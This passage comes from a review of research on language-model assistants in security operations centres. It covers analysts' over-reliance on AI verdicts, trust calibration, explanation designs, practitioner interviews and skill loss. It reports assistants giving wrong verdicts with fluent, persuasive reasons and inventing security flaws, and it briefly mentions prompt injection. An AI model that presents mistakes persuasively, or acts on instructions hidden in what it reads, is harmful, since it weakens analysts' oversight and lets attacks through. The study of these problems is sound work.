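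But Lyell and colleagues found a larger effect for false alarms. They asked 120 medical students to prescribe drugs with a system that was supposed to warn them of dangerous prescriptions. Students missed 49% of the dangerous prescriptions without the system and 78% when it was on but failed to warn them. When it wrongly warned them about a safe drug, the share who withheld it rose from 7% to 64%. The students had been told to check every warning against a drug reference built into the system.

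Different starting points may explain the contrast with the phishing trial. Unaided students rarely withheld a safe drug, so a false warning could change many of their decisions. Unaided analysts already flagged nearly half of the harmless emails that Bono used for false positives, so a false warning could change fewer of theirs. One trial is not enough to conclude that analysts can generally resist a false "malicious" verdict.

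### Other experiments in security work

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared 11 master's students working without a language model with 10 who could use any they liked. The students had a background in security but were not SOC analysts. Those with a model did better on the easy and medium tasks. For example, 88% of them recognised one legitimate email as harmless, compared with 18% of the unaided group.

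Students with a model were less reliable on the hard tasks. The correct answer to one question was "threat intelligence sharing", in which organisations exchange information about attacks, but several of these students chose a different defence, such as automated response. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that people accept wrong answers from a model because it sounds confident. This is plausible, but they do not report what the models suggested. A student might have followed bad advice, misunderstood good advice or ignored the model.

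The paper is also inconsistent about another hard task, matching defences to threats. According to the text, students with a model often misapplied redundancy (keeping spare copies of systems and data), but the chart shows that all of them matched it to ransomware, which is a sound choice.

Pekaric and colleagues also claim that psychologically resilient people make better use of a model. In the group with a model, resilience correlated strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.86). But the ten students' resilience scores had a standard deviation of less than one point on a scale from 6 to 30, so the result depends on tiny differences between them.

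In the matching task, everyone with a model gave the same answer for two of the four defences, while only 55% of the unaided group agreed on each. The shared answers were reasonable in this case, but when a model is wrong, a second analyst who consults the same model may well repeat the mistake, so asking a colleague becomes a weaker check.

How definite a model sounds may also matter. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that this affected people's trust and whether they revised their decisions, in an experiment with 58 people on phishing and intrusion detection.

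People can spend longer checking and still miss the error. Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026), in *Decompiling the Synergy*, studied 24 experts and 24 novices in reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Each participant analysed one program with a language model and another without. Three participants reported a non-existent security flaw that the model had suggested, although they had spent more than three times as long as average on the sections of code the model had flagged.

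They may have been testing the claim or trying to build on it, and three cases are too few to show how common this is. Basque and colleagues found misunderstandings in 20 of the 96 written solutions, ten written with the model and ten without it, but only the model's users described something that was not there. Other users caught the model's errors. One expert noticed that a different flaw reported by the model was not real, and a novice who had tried the same feature decided it would be better to search for flaws unaided.

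## Do explanations help analysts judge when to trust the assistant?

Explanations help when they give the analyst something quick to check. Otherwise they can make a wrong verdict more convincing, because an assistant can explain a mistake as fluently as a correct answer. In Bono's phishing trial, every wrong verdict came with a plausible reason, and analysts often accepted it. Few experiments have tested explanations on people who work in security, and fewer have measured whether the explanations helped them judge when to trust the assistant.

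### How to measure calibrated trust

Analysts with calibrated trust accept the assistant's right outputs and reject its wrong ones. Researchers can measure this by including some outputs they know to be wrong and calculating

calibration gap = share of right outputs accepted − share of wrong outputs accepted.

Analysts can accept the right number of verdicts overall and still accept the wrong ones. Suppose 90 of an assistant's 100 verdicts are right, and an analyst accepts 90 at random. The analyst will accept about 81 of the 90 right verdicts and 9 of the 10 wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates is zero. If every alert is either benign or malicious, about 82 of the final decisions will be correct, compared with 90 if the analyst had accepted everything. If another analyst also accepts 90 verdicts, but only 3 of the wrong ones, the gap is 67 percentage points and 94 decisions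 are correct.

In the phishing trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts and reasons agreed with 86% of its correct verdicts and 50% of its wrong ones, a gap of 36 points. The control group's unaided judgments matched 68% of the correct verdicts and 33% of the wrong ones, a gap of 35 points. Seeing the agent's output made analysts agree with it more often, whether or not it was right.

Bono's trial had no group that saw verdicts without reasons, so it can't show how much the reasons contributed. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes an experiment on screening ideas that did make this comparison. It reports that adding written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the AI's advice to reject an idea, including when the advice was wrong. Closing an alert is similar to rejecting an idea, but the experiment did not involve security work.

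Many studies instead use a trust questionnaire, which measures how people feel about a system, not what they do with its output. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, found that when people reported less trust, they did not consistently rely on the system less. In a study of airport baggage screening, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners followed an automated aid more than novices did, but the two groups' trust ratings did not differ significantly. The ratings were related to compliance (usually defined as acting on an aid's alarms) only among novices. Reliance, in the narrower sense of accepting the aid's all-clear (the equivalent of a benign verdict), was not significantly related to the ratings in either group. That analysis included only 12 certified screeners,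 so it could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

### Four kinds of explanation compared

Mona Rajhans, a manager at the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, compared four kinds of explanation in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 simulated alerts, four for each kind of explanation, as a real threat, a benign anomaly or a false positive.

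One display showed the AI's confidence as a bar. Another gave the AI's reasons in two or three sentences. A third gave a counterfactual, which described what would have changed the verdict. For example, it might say that the alert would have had lower priority if the source address were not on a list of known threats. The hybrid display showed a confidence bar and let participants open a written reason beneath it.

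| Measure | Confidence | Plain-language reason | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Time per alert | 18.4 seconds | 16.7 seconds | 21.2 seconds | 19.1 seconds |
| Mental effort (NASA-TLX, 0 to 100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust questionnaire (0 to 100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Decisions changed after reading | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

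Participants were significantly more accurate with counterfactuals than with confidence scores or plain-language reasons, but counterfactuals took the most time and effort. The hybrid did at least as well with less effort. Its lead over counterfactuals was about four decisions out of 96, which could easily be due to chance.

The statistics look too strong for so few decisions. Each person had only four alerts for each kind of explanation, so luck alone should make individual scores vary widely. If all the alerts were equally difficult, the differences in accuracy would give an *F* statistic of about 3, but the paper reports 18.4. Participants' scores would have to be unusually alike to produce that figure.

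A more basic problem is that Rajhans does not report how often the AI was wrong. If it was nearly always right, the most persuasive explanation would also produce the most accurate decisions, and the experiment would be weak evidence of whether explanations help analysts catch the AI's errors. The paper's "trust calibration" score doesn't show this either, because it comes from a questionnaire. The paper also reports the share of decisions that changed, but not how many changed from wrong to right.

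Rajhans also concludes that novices trusted plain-language reasons too much. Participants read these reasons quickly and sometimes accepted them uncritically, which fits the phishing result, but the paper doesn't report separate acceptance rates for novices and analysts. The finding is a reasonable warning for training new staff, though it is based on 12 students at most.

In a larger experiment, reported in *You Know Why, but Still Rely* (Roch, Sievers and colleagues, 2026), 139 people with security knowledge worked with an AI to block malicious web domains. Explanations did not improve their performance or make the task feel more demanding, and those who used them reported less trust in the AI. Participants' comments suggest that they had their own criteria for a malicious domain and became doubtful when they saw that the AI used different ones. This doubt would have been useful if it had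 mainly concerned the AI's wrong answers, but the lack of improvement in performance suggests that it did not.

### Explanations that analysts say they trust

Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 analysts with one to seven years of experience. Participants were willing to accept less accurate output if the explanation seemed relevant and cited evidence. One participant said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time in almost 60% of cases, and that analysts would learn from experience which cases those were. But analysts could learn this only if the output contained some sign of whether it was right, or if someone later told them which verdicts had been wrong.

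Analysts in different roles wanted different explanations. Tier 1 analysts wanted a short summary, the suspicious indicators and the next step, while Tier 2 analysts wanted an account of how several alerts fitted together. Tier 3 analysts wanted details of the model and its uncertainty. Confidence scores alone did not satisfy people. One SOC manager wanted to know what a 92% score was based on, such as particular logs or past incidents.

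Rastogi and colleagues coded statements from the interviews for trust and level of detail, and used them to draw a curve on which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. The curve reflects what analysts said they would trust and doesn't show how much detail helps them catch a mistake.

The paper also reports a small simulation in which analysts triaged ten alerts. Those with explanations adapted to their role took 3.3 minutes per alert instead of 4.1, and their trust matched the model's confidence 82% of the time instead of 64%. The paper does not report how many people took part or how they were chosen. Matching the model's confidence is also the wrong goal when the model is confident but wrong, because an analyst who trusted the mistake would count as a success.

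### Confidence scores and the cost of errors

Even a well-calibrated confidence score can mislead analysts. Suppose that 12% of the alerts an assistant scores as "12% likely malicious" really are attacks. Many analysts would close an alert with that score, but if a missed attack does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, they should escalate it.

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, by Israt Jahan Chowdhury and Md Abu Yousuf Tanvir, proposes displays that take these costs into account. If *p* is the chance that an alert is an attack, closing it has an expected cost of *p* times the cost of a missed attack. Escalating it costs (1 − *p*) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice when

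*p* ≥ cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack).

The proposed display would correct the model's scores for over- or under-confidence, flag uncertain cases and recommend escalation when the corrected score is above a threshold. If missing a real threat is considered ten times as bad as escalating a false alarm, that threshold is 1/11, or 9.1%.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the idea on a public dataset of network traffic, using fixed rules instead of analysts. The table shows the results for the simpler of their two detection models.

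| Rule in place of the analyst | Missed attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate at a raw score of 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Escalate at a raw score of 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 |
| Escalate at a corrected score of 9.1% | 2,286 | 20,396 |

With the other model, the proposed rule cut missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007, compared with the 50% rule. Software applied the lower threshold in this simulation, so the figures don't show whether analysts would follow the recommendation, or keep following it after a week of extra false alarms. The simulation also includes a rule to escalate highly uncertain alerts even when they are below the threshold. This rule never has any effect, because it covers only alerts with scores between 45% and 55%, which are already far above the 9.1% threshold.

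*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes a study to test the display itself, in which 25 students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts with three versions of the screen. Chowdhury and Tanvir had not run the study when they published the paper.

Experiments outside security give some reason for caution. Cau (2025) summarises several in which people trusted an AI more when it displayed high confidence, and agreed with it more when they were told it had high accuracy. This is useful if the confidence scores match how often the AI is right, because analysts can then focus on the doubtful cases. But even then, about one in 20 alerts labelled benign with 95% confidence is an attack, and analysts can't tell from the score which one.

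### Wording and early mistakes

People also respond to how certain the assistant sounds. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026), participants triaged a series of simulated alerts with an AI that sometimes gave misleading advice. They accepted its recommendations more readily when the wording was assertive, and some mentioned its tone when they explained their decisions. When the AI often expressed high confidence, participants also seemed to start accepting its advice with little checking sooner.

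Some participants relied on the AI increasingly as the session went on. Others saw it make an early mistake and kept checking and overriding its advice even after it had improved. If this happens in real SOCs, analysts could ignore a good assistant because it did badly in its first week, or become careless because it happened to do well.

The evidence for this is thin. Malamas and Koutras do not report the number of participants or the size of the effects, and not all participants were SOC analysts. They also say that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the AI behaving the same way. If so, everyone saw the same early mistakes, and the two groups may have differed in who noticed them or in how suspicious people were at the start.

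### Showing evidence, deciding first and arguing both sides

The eSentire researchers recommended that assistants show evidence before a verdict, so that analysts begin to form their own view. This adds reading time, and the Tier 1 analysts interviewed by Rastogi and colleagues wanted less to read during triage. People may also skip the evidence: *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found that participants in an online study often spent little time on explanations. The university's analysts valued screenshots as evidence but received them in the same draft as the verdict, so that project did not test whether the order matters.

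A stricter design makes analysts record their own verdict before they see the assistant's. Researchers call this a cognitive forcing function, a design that makes people think before they can accept an answer. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, such designs reduce over-reliance more reliably than explanations do in one-off decisions. But three of them failed to reduce bias in a study where 373 people assessed the risk of violence in psychiatric cases, particularly among participants who did not enjoy effortful thinking.

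Users tend to dislike this kind of help. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes an earlier experiment in which users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) adds that too much interruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse. Experienced analysts who already distrust AI might also dismiss good advice once they have committed to a different answer.

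The main drawback of deciding first in a SOC would be time, because an analyst who investigates fully before seeing the assistant's draft saves little beyond the writing. A team could instead do this for a random sample of tickets. If it handles 100 tickets a day and a manual investigation takes 15 minutes, doing this for one ticket in ten would take two and a half hours a day. The team would also learn how often its unaided judgment differs from the assistant's. Nobody appears to have tested deciding first on SOC analysts.

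An assistant can also give arguments for and against each possible verdict without choosing one. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool of this kind for classifying network alerts. The tool selected the information most relevant to each alert and showed how strongly each item counted for or against each type of attack. Of the thirteen people who tried it, only one had used an intrusion detection system before.

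| Information shown | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 65.4% | 187 seconds |
| Only what the AI selected | 86.5% | 142 seconds |
| The AI's selection, with the option to see everything | 65.4% | 183 seconds |

The improvement from 65.4% to 86.5% is 11 more correct decisions out of 52. Seven of the 11 were on harmless alerts that the AI could not easily distinguish from attacks. Nobody judged these correctly when shown everything, but seven of 13 people did when shown the AI's selection. Average trust in the explanations fell slightly, however, from 5.23 to 4.95, so researchers who relied only on a trust questionnaire would have ranked the better display lower.

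The experiment is better evidence for showing less information than for arguing both sides. All three set-ups showed participants arguments for and against each type of attack, and none gave a verdict, so the experiment couldn't compare the two approaches. The display also summarised the evidence for each type of attack, so people could probably guess which answer the AI favoured. The option to see everything always came last, when participants may have been tired. It also confused some of them, who treated the two views as two versions of the AI that disagreed.

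Challenging an assistant's verdict can make the assistant itself more accurate. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) describes AIDA, an agent that must state a conclusion. The model then reviews that conclusion in a separate session, without the earlier reasoning, and a final step requires stronger evidence to close an alert. With the same model and alerts, these steps cut the share of missed attacks from 40.4% to 3.1%. Review within the original session sometimes introduced new errors. The test involved no people, so it doesn't show whether analysts would catch the remaining mistakes if they could read the review's objections.

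### Which explanations expose a mistake

*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task without help. This may be why explanations so often help less than hoped in security, where benign verdicts are hard to check.

An assistant might call a login alert benign because the login came from the "usual location", even though a second login from another country followed a minute later. This plain-language explanation is true and reassuring, but it doesn't mention the second login. A confidence score of 96% is no more helpful, because the analyst has no way to check it.

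Counterfactuals help when they point to something the assistant has not already checked. If the analyst learns that a login from another country within the hour would have changed the verdict, they could search for one in a few seconds and discover the mistake. But if they learn only that an unusual location would have changed the verdict, they might confirm that the first location was normal and feel more certain of the wrong answer.

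An extract from the sign-in log would help if it showed the period the assistant had searched, because the analyst could see that the search stopped too soon. This may matter for many missed attacks, since *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* found that agents' misses were strongly associated with failing to retrieve evidence. A good explanation of a benign verdict might include a short list of the logs and time periods that the assistant did not search. Researchers could test this by planting attacks in those gaps and counting how many more of them analysts catch with the list.

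## What do practitioners say stands in the way?

Practitioners mostly say that the assistant has too little information about the organisation it protects, and many blame their own SOC for this more than the model. They also fear that colleagues will stop checking the assistant's output. The fullest account comes from Thurner and colleagues, who interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026.

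### How the interviews worked

Seven of the 25 people were analysts, nine were security engineers and six were managers or chief information security officers. The other three were red teamers, who test an organisation's defences by attacking them. Nineteen worked in Europe.

The interviews averaged 79 minutes. On a private online whiteboard, each participant listed every use for a language model they could think of, then placed each one on a grid by how useful and feasible it seemed. Next they drew their ideal workflow with a model in it and argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks that the researchers had chosen: hallucination (invented or inaccurate information), bias, over-reliance, data leaks and model drift, in which a model's performance worsens as threats change.

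Thurner and colleagues recorded whether each claim came from actual use, and asked when they were unsure, because people talking about a new technology easily mix what they have done with what they imagine. A manager's description of a system their SOC was running counted as experience, but if the same manager then described a problem that had not yet happened, that counted as expectation.

This distinction is much less useful in the study's summary tables, where one person's experience is enough to mark a finding as experience-based. A problem that one participant had experienced and nine had imagined is marked the same way as one that all ten had experienced. Reviewers for the conference that accepted the paper made the same objection.

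The sample also leans towards people who like these tools. The recruitment message named the topic, and the researchers turned away three people who had never used a language model. The interviews are therefore good evidence of the obstacles adopters face, but not of why other SOCs decided against adopting.

### What participants thought would work

Participants came up with 15 uses. They rated writing incident reports and summarising threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) as both useful and feasible. One engineer's SOC was testing automated report text at the time of the interview, and the engineer later told the researchers that it was in regular use. These ratings fit the eSentire log, in which analysts asked for help with writing far more often than with alerts.

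Participants saw incident analysis as potentially very useful but much less feasible. They were also sceptical about having a model search raw logs for attacks. One said that a SOC can't "roll the dice" when it generates alarms, and another pointed out that their organisation produces millions of log entries a day.

Incident analysis covers several different jobs, and opinions about them varied, so the low rating is a poor guide to any one of them. Participants thought triage would be feasible if the model could compare each alert with earlier ones, although nobody had built such a tool. They considered unscrambling deliberately obscured malware an "unsolvable problem" for these models. One company with more than 150,000 employees already had a model triaging "impossible traveller" alerts, which appear when one account logs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time.

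### What happens when context is missing

One SOC manager's model kept flagging the nightly backups as suspicious. Large encrypted transfers at night look very much like data theft, and the model had no information about when the organisation makes its backups. A new analyst might make the same mistake on the first night, but a colleague would explain that the transfers were backups. A model without the backup schedule or a record of earlier verdicts can repeat the mistake every night.

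*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) gives some idea of how missing context affects detection, although it describes a test of automated detectors on prepared datasets, not of a chat assistant. Without the inventory of devices and their owners, two of the detection methods produced 51 false positives a day instead of 31, because they could no longer connect a person's laptop with that person's account and raised a separate alert for each. Removing the on-call schedule, which shows who has a reason to work at night, added nine false positives a day for one set of rules. Removing a register of software builds made no measurable difference, so some records matter much more than others.

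An agent's designers may not be able to supply this information. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* acknowledges that some alerts stay ambiguous until the agent can look up what an account is for, what a machine does or whether somebody approved the maintenance. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader’s Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* (2026), a blog post from a security automation vendor, gives the example of a message about gift cards, which may be a good sign of phishing at a pharmaceutical company but is routine at a large retailer.

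As with the university's tunnels, a blanket instruction to ignore large transfers at night could hide an attack. A safer instruction would name the machines, the destination and the usual volume, but someone would have to update it whenever the backup system changed.

### Scattered data and generic answers

Much of the missing information exists, but in tools that don't work together. One engineer told Thurner and colleagues that many customers had bought a variety of security products but configured them badly or never deployed them. Participants raised this problem only when they discussed tools built on a model. It didn't come up for chatbots, presumably because analysts copy and paste information between systems themselves.

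Hahn and colleagues also found fragmented and unclear data during fieldwork in a multinational company, so the complaint doesn't rest on interviews alone. The problem predates AI assistants and extends beyond the SOC. When the SANS Institute asked 69 security leaders for the biggest barrier to making full use of their SOC, the most common answer (24%) was that the SOC could not see the whole organisation.

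General-purpose models give general answers when they lack local information. A red teamer described ChatGPT as "one LLM for the whole world". An engineer who had used a model to write detection rules found that it lacked information about the products and mixed things up. Participants often suggested training a model on the SOC's own data, but said they lacked suitable examples and expertise. One analyst called the effort "disproportionate" and expected to depend on whatever vendors sell.

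### Confidential data

SOCs are often most reluctant to share the records that would make an assistant less generic, which can include customers' logs, details of past incidents, patient records and financial transactions. All but one of the participants distrusted language model providers. Worry about data leaks is common outside SOCs too. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), 34% of respondents named leaks through generative AI as their leading concern about the technology, up from 22% a year earlier.

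Almost all of Thurner and colleagues' participants thought they could easily solve the problem by running a model on their own premises, yet 19 of the 25 reported using commercial cloud models in their SOC. These findings may be consistent, because an analyst can ask a public chatbot about a command without pasting in a customer's data, as eSentire's policy required. But running a model in-house may be harder than participants believed. In Casoria and colleagues' cost model, the most accurate in-house model cost more than it saved.

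Rules about confidential data are also easy to break. One chief information security officer said employees forwarded data to their private email accounts so they could put it into ChatGPT. A SOC that bans public chatbots without offering a usable alternative will probably see more of this.

### Unclear duties and unclear blame

European participants disagreed about what the law requires. One analyst was convinced there were no regulations "at all", while an engineer called the rules "showstoppers", especially for automation. Participants in the United States were much less worried. The researchers did not examine the law, so these answers are evidence of confusion but do not establish a SOC's legal duties.

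Participants also didn't know who would be held responsible for an assistant's mistake. One security chief asked whether it would be the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor, and doubted that a customer hit by ransomware would care how the technology worked. The usual answer is the analyst who approves the output. That is reasonable if the analyst has time to check the evidence, but much less fair if the SOC expects a decision in two minutes and the assistant doesn't show which logs it searched.

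Managers and staff may disagree about whether their organisation has rules for AI. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) found that half of security leaders said their organisation had a formal programme for managing AI risks, compared with 36% of practitioners. The figure for leaders is imprecise because the survey included only 57 of them, alongside 536 practitioners. A survey published by Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, found that executives were 1.6 times as likely as practitioners to be highly concerned about how their organisation governs AI.

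Many of Thurner and colleagues' participants also worried about deliberate manipulation, since attackers can influence text that an assistant reads, such as an email or a log entry.

### Why over-reliance worried them most

Participants in almost all the interviews gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. Most also considered the effects of hallucinations serious. They thought data leaks would do great harm but were preventable, and regarded model drift as manageable. Opinions on bias varied widely, and some dismissed it altogether.

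Participants feared that relying too much on the assistant could let an attack through unnoticed. An analyst can review and dismiss a false alarm, but an intruder whose activity the assistant has classified as harmless may stay in the network for months. Over-reliance also makes the other risks worse, because analysts who trust the assistant too much are less likely to catch invented facts before they do damage.

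Over-reliance can also cancel out an improvement in the model. Suppose an assistant calls 10% of attacks benign and analysts accept 46% of these wrong verdicts, as they did in Bono's phishing trial. Then 4.6% of attacks get through. A model that missed only 5% would cut this to 2.3%, but only if analysts kept checking as carefully as before. If they came to accept 92% of its wrong benign verdicts, 4.6% would still get through. A model that makes very few mistakes may be the hardest to supervise, although one engineer rightly argued that over-reliance would stop mattering if models never made any.

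Thurner and colleagues may have encouraged the high rating by defining over-reliance for participants as "excessive" dependence that may reduce "necessary" human oversight. Few security professionals would call that a minor risk. Still, participants explained the danger in their own words, and some had noticed the behaviour in themselves. Participants named seven human factors behind over-reliance.

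| Factor | How it leads to over-reliance |
|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | Analysts who know less about the subject trust suggestions more than senior colleagues do |
| Familiarisation | Constant use makes people less able to check independently |
| Normalisation | Trust grows, and people gradually stop questioning the output |
| Time pressure | Busy analysts accept the output as a shortcut |
| Burnout and fatigue | Exhausted analysts have less energy for critical thought |
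| Presentation bias | A wrong answer can come with a coherent explanation |
| Identification | Analysts feel less accountable when they share the decision with an AI system |

The experiments on explanations support the point about presentation, but the evidence on expertise is less clear. In Bono's trial, analysts with less than a year's experience caught more attacks than their seniors. Certified baggage screeners followed an automated aid more than novices did. Some participants in Thurner and colleagues' study thought that only experts can reliably spot a model's errors. If those participants are right, junior staff, who are supposed to benefit most from an assistant, are also the least able to supervise it.

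Most participants wanted models to lean towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. This makes sense for a single alert, given the damage a missed attack can do. But over a whole shift, extra alarms add to time pressure and fatigue, which participants blamed in part for over-reliance. An analyst who has just dismissed 50 false alarms may not read the next alert closely.

### Safeguards proposed and safeguards used

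Almost every participant mentioned retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) as a safeguard. In RAG, software searches the organisation's own documents for passages relevant to a question and gives the model both the passages and the question. For the backup alerts, it might find the backup schedule. Only one participant reported using RAG, to train new employees. Another participant's SOC had a knowledge base that staff could question in plain language, which may also use RAG.

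RAG also depends on up-to-date documentation. It won't help if nobody has written down the backup schedule, or if the document describes a system that the company replaced last year. Participants proposed training models on their own data as another general remedy, but none had done it. Others imagined using a second model to check the first.

Human review was much more common. Most participants wanted people to keep the final decision and said they routinely checked the model's output. In one SOC, experienced colleagues cross-checked it by hand. But a few participants admitted that they didn't always verify it. Thurner and colleagues warn that people may have overstated how thoroughly they check, so the true number is probably higher.

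One SOC manager predicted how a team might stop reviewing a model's work without anyone deciding to. People find that a model works well in their private lives, then that it also works in their jobs, and one day they skip the review. They skip it again, and the model gradually makes more of the decisions, although the team still has a human in the loop on paper. Admissions from other participants make this prediction easy to believe.

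Many organisations would struggle to notice such a change. In Bromiley's survey, 39% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI for security tasks informally, with no policy, so it may be nobody's job to check the output. Time and cost savings were the most commonly tracked measure of success, at 45%, while only 25% tracked recall. These savings look better when analysts stop checking.

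### Pressure to adopt anyway

Despite these worries, many participants wanted to go ahead, often saying they had little choice. Attackers were using language models too, and defenders felt they had to keep up. Security chiefs added that people could not handle the volume of alerts without automation. One engineer described the pressure to adopt the technology in their own SOC as "immense" and saw "no turning back". Another predicted that organisations working intensively with it now would have a large advantage in a few years.

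Thurner and colleagues conclude that SOCs are adopting language models despite unresolved doubts about reliability because they see few alternatives, and fear that competition will push SOCs to adopt the models before safeguards are ready. Their sample included only people who had already used these models, so it can't show how strong the pressure is across the industry. Swimlane, which has a commercial interest in companies buying AI, complains that too many deploy it first and look for a use afterwards, sometimes "because the board said to".

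### Is the SOC or the model to blame?

About half of the participants blamed unreliable output on missing context, and some questioned whether most SOCs were mature enough to use a language model well. Thurner and colleagues' main explanation is that the SOC's readiness limits what assistants can do more than the model does. The backup example fits this explanation well, because a more capable model with the same inputs might request the backup schedule but could not infer it.

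There are good reasons to doubt the broader claim. Participants were experts in security, not in AI, and one engineer who used language models daily admitted he or she did not really understand what they do. The researchers warn that participants may have misjudged the causes of failures. They also did not measure how mature each SOC was, so they could not check whether better-prepared SOCs had fewer problems. The conference reviewers called this "an important missing piece".

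Models also improved a good deal during the 16 months of interviews. Someone who called a task infeasible in January 2025 was judging different models from someone interviewed in April 2026, but the ratings combine both. Answers could go out of date quickly, as with the engineer whose SOC moved from testing reports to using them. Problems with scattered data and unclear responsibility will probably last longer, because a new model doesn't fix them.

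Participants feared missed attacks more than false alarms, but missing context also seems to explain missed attacks less well. When the *Dynamic Reasoning* researchers withheld the inventory and other records, recall barely changed. By contrast, the AIDA agent missed far fewer attacks with the same model and alerts after its designers changed how it reviewed its conclusions. Both results come from prepared datasets, so real SOCs may differ, but they suggest that the assistant's design matters a lot. Some participants also believed that models would always fail against new attack tools, a problem that better records would not fix.

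Recent surveys don't settle whether the obstacles are organisational or technological. In the SANS SOC survey, 43% of respondents used AI without having made it part of a defined workflow. SANS calls this an organisational problem, not a technological one, but a team might leave a tool out of its workflow because the tool is unreliable. In the World Economic Forum's survey, the hurdles to using AI for cybersecurity that organisations named most often were a lack of knowledge or skills (54%), the need for human oversight (41%) and uncertainty about risk (39%). The first supports the view that the problem is organisational, but the other two could equally reflect doubts about the technology.

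In Bromiley's results, the main difficulty in 2025 was connecting AI to existing systems. In 2026, the leading concerns were transparency and trust in AI decisions (40%), the effectiveness of vendors' AI (38%) and hallucination (34%). The share of practitioners reporting significant shortcomings in threat detection and response rose from 45% to 63%, and about two-thirds said that an AI tool had pointed their team in the wrong direction at least once in the past year. More organisations were using the tools, and for more demanding work, so these figures don't mean that the tools got worse. Only 10% of the respondents were SOC analysts.

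The survey is not fully independent either. SANS Institute (2026) lists 14 sponsors, including Microsoft, Google and Swimlane, and Bromiley works for Prophet Security, which sells AI tools to SOCs. Still, reporting widespread failures does not obviously help sell such tools. Swimlane misreads the survey when it claims that only 37% trust AI because 63% report shortcomings, since people can know a tool's faults and still trust it for some tasks.

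Vendors' own surveys warrant more caution. *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* (Kelly, 2026) reports a survey by Dropzone AI, another seller of these tools, in which 39% of respondents had AI in full production. Prophet Security found that 40% were running it and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it. Of the teams that had built their own AI tools, 46% had scrapped or replaced them. Prophet Security attributes the differences in results to how teams operate the technology, which is close to the readiness claim. That conclusion also suits a company that sells ready-made tools, and the 46% figure could mean that many of the home-made tools did not work well enough.

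## What skills does working with an assistant require, and which may be lost?

Analysts who work with an assistant have to check its investigations and supply the context it lacks. Both are hard for someone who has never investigated an alert alone. Yet junior analysts are supposed to benefit most from an assistant. Assistants also take over the routine alerts on which juniors have traditionally learned the job, so a SOC could end up with fewer people able to check a growing number of investigations.

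### Investigating, checking and directing

An analyst working without an assistant starts with the alert and works out what to look up. For a login from an unfamiliar country, the analyst might compare it with the user's earlier logins, ask whether the user is travelling, and check what the account did next.

An analyst checking an assistant's work starts from a finished draft, and the hard part is noticing a missing step. If the assistant examined the login but not the email-forwarding rule that the account created ten minutes later, the draft won't mention the rule, so the analyst has to know from other cases that intruders often create one. Checking also takes some knowledge that manual work never required, such as knowing that the assistant tends to treat an example in an alert's reference link as a finding.

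Directing an assistant means giving it the right context and instructions. Some of the university's analysts wrote their own standing instructions, but they had already been in the job for at least six months. Beginners can find it difficult to ask even a simple question. In the experiment by Tariq and colleagues, one participant said the hardest part was working out what to ask and how to word it. Another did not know what information the assistant had.

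Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from an industry consortium, compares the skills listed in job postings for SOC analysts before and after AI agents arrived. The older list includes writing SIEM searches, scripting and triage. The newer one adds supervising agents, validating their output and recognising prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an assistant reads. Cisco argues that the newer skills still depend on the older ones, because people who cannot read a record of network traffic cannot judge a machine's reasoning about it. The argument is persuasive, but job postings don't show which skills help analysts catch errors.

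An analyst who has closed 500 tickets with an assistant may get better at spotting its usual mistakes but worse at investigating when it is offline. An experiment that tests people only with the assistant switched on would miss the decline.

### What non-experts gained from a language model

Tariq and colleagues tested whether a language model could make up for a lack of expertise. In the phishing task, 34 people from varied backgrounds judged six emails, three alone and three with Llama 2, a small model from Meta. In the intrusion task, 24 people who studied or researched cybersecurity judged four samples of network traffic, two alone and then two with GPT-4. None of the 24 was a professional analyst, but half had PhDs, so the group was not typical of new SOC staff.

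| Measure | Model alone | People alone | People with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing: precision | 60% | 73% | 77% |
| Phishing: recall | 100% | 91% | 94% |
| Intrusion: precision | 100% | 73% | 78% |
| Intrusion: recall | 50% | 59% | 75% |

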